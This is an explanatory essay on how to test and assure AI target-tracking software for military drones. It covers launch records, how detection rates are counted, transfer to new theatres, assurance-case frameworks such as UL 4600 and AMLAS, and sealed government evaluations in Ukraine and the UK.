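To support a reliability claim, the unit has to start the record before each flight. It enters a row for every launch with the software version, the task, the expected conditions and how much the software will do without a pilot, and nobody can delete the row later. The developer and the buyer agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, such as losing track of the truck for more than five seconds. After the flight, the unit adds the conditions it actually met, the outcome and any moment when a pilot took over.

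Lost drones stay in the record as a separate count, so buyers can see how much of the success rate depends on the developer's explanation of the losses.

Even a modest-looking detection rate can be hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were counted. Software trained on the Avengers data detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in drone video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. To count "all" targets, someone has to find the ones that the software missed. If reviewers find 1,000 vehicles in a set of videos and the software finds 700 of them, the measured rate is 70 percent, but if camouflage nets hid another 300 from both, the true rate is 54 percent.

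The ministry does not explain how it counted the targets or give a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because software that marked every object as a target would detect nearly all the real ones. The system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so reviewers could closely check a random sample of a few hundred and publish both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

### Taking the tracker somewhere else

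To test whether the benefit carries over to another war, the developer should fly both trackers in the new place. Suppose the combat-trained tracker led by 5 percentage points in Ukraine, but on a wooded coast, against a crew with different jammers, it succeeds on 66 percent of flights and the other tracker on 65 percent. The Ukrainian data contributed almost nothing there, but a developer who flew only the combat-trained tracker might credit that data because the tracker still worked on most flights.

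Tests should vary the enemy, the terrain and the aircraft separately as well as together, because each change may need a different remedy. A few well-measured flights might be enough to adjust the software to a new aircraft, while an unfamiliar jammer could make much of the training data useless. The developer could also measure how many local flights each tracker needs to reach 75 percent. If combat data from Ukraine reduced that number from 2,000 to 200, the data would be valuable even if the tracker did badly at first.

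Real events may provide some partial tests. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* reported that in March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iran's Shahed drones. Ukraine knows the Shahed well, but not the terrain or the local defenses. Comparing interception rates from before and after the specialists arrived would be informative, though mostly about the value of experienced people.

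British companies will face the problem more directly. Under a competition announced in September 2026, up to 12 of them can use Ukrainian data to build models for drone swarms, and their proposals must suit both countries' needs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* lists hunting submarines in the North Atlantic among the possible uses, and thermal video of tanks will presumably not help much with that task.

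### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Simulations, range trials and combat records each support part of a claim about the tracker, so someone has to explain how the parts fit together. In an assurance case, the developer does this by stating a main claim, breaking it into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each.

The UL 4600 standard guides developers in writing a safety case for fully automated vehicles. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), written while the standard was a draft, describes the standard's approach as repeatable assessment of the safety case throughout a system's life.

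The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns of argument for learned components and a process for producing the evidence during development. The six stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. The process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake.

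*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is for components based on offline supervised learning. AMLAS therefore suits a tracker that stays fixed between releases, but not one that keeps learning in flight.

For the drone with the jammed link, the main claim might be that this version keeps the right truck in view for two minutes on at least 90 percent of the unit's jammed flights and does no harm when it fails. Six smaller claims could support this main claim.

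| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The listed conditions match the unit's missions | Recent launch records and measurements of jamming | A move to a city |
| The tracker recognizes trucks in those conditions | Recordings hidden from the developer | A leak of the test recordings |
| It works on the drone's own computer and camera | Bench tests and a range trial | A cheaper camera |
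| It works against a real enemy | A complete launch record | Many unexplained losses |
| The drone flies home safely after losing the truck | Hazard analysis, simulation and range tests | A flight outside the permitted area |
| Someone will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring, with limits for withdrawing the software | Nobody having the job |

The evidence in one row can make up for a weakness in another, as when a range trial covers conditions that the launch record lacks. But doubts add up, so assessors who have 5 percent doubt about each of the six claims could have as much as 30 percent doubt about the main one.

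The 90 percent also needs a justification. Dong and colleagues suggest using existing regulatory principles, such as the requirement that a learned system be at least as good overall as the people or conventional system it replaces. A pilot cannot steer this drone over a jammed radio link, so the fair comparison may be with a drone controlled by optical fiber.

An assurance case also has to change with the system. The 2020 technical notes describe a DARPA project that aimed to replace evidence from development with values measured in use. For the drone, a range trial might at first support a failure rate of 8 percent, and the rate from the launch record would then replace that figure each month. If the rate passed 10 percent, the main claim would no longer hold, and the unit would have to stop relying on the tracker or accept a weaker claim.

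A neat table can make a bad argument look sound, especially if the developer wrote it and wants to sell the product. An independent assessor should try to refute each claim, starting with those with the least evidence.

### Testing without telling the enemy

Armies and companies have a good reason not to publish all of this, because a table of failure rates for each type of jammer would show an enemy which jammer to use. That justifies restricting who sees the results, but it doesn't justify failing to measure them.

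In a sealed evaluation, the developer gives the finished model to a government tester, who runs it on data the developer has never seen. Only the buyer and other authorized people get the detailed scores. The tester can still publish the method, including the number of flights, the definition of failure and who judged the results. A company could also publish only the difference between its two trackers' scores. That would support its claim about combat data without revealing when either tracker fails.

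Ukraine already lets outsiders use combat data without taking copies. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the defense ministry protects soldiers by removing identifying details from the Avengers Labs data and delaying its release, and that British companies will work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset.

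The Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform built on software from the US company Palantir, began with images of aerial targets. Vetted Ukrainian companies can train, test and validate their models on it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies were using it by June 2026. But the ministry describes companies validating their own models, and its announcements don't mention an independent examiner or a reserved test set.

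Britain has built something closer to an independent testing system. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes a government platform that can compare up to 100 suppliers' models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. According to Advai (2025), the company that helped develop the platform, suppliers submit trained models, which all undergo identical tests, and the results go to a secure dashboard.

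The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice from September 2026, opened a competition on this platform for software that detects military objects from autonomous drones. The ministry promises to judge suppliers on how their models perform, not on written proposals alone. The first stage was scheduled for September 16 to October 11, and the second for later in October.

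The arena is meant as a filter before fuller testing. Advai defines reliability as consistent behavior under normal conditions, not the probability of completing a mission. Comparing many models also makes the winner look more accurate than it is. If 100 equally good models each had a 70 percent chance of getting any image right, and their errors were independent, the best score on a test of 500 images would be about 75 percent by luck. The testers can avoid this by scoring the finalists again on new images. They would also need new images after giving suppliers feedback, or suppliers could gradually adapt their models to the test.

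The British and Ukrainian schemes would work well together. Ukraine could reserve its newest recordings as a test set, and British evaluators could run every model on them. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, signed with Ukraine in August 2026, at least allows for this. It lists "joint assurance" as an aim, although it is not legally binding. In the United States, officials were still looking for a tool to test AI models against benchmarks in early 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

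A hidden set of recordings has the same limits as any replay, so a sealed evaluation of the whole tracker would also need flights on a closed range. Governments could release some of the results later. If jamming changes as fast as developers say, most failure rates from two years ago should be of little use to an enemy, and the tester could withhold any that reveal an unfixed weakness.
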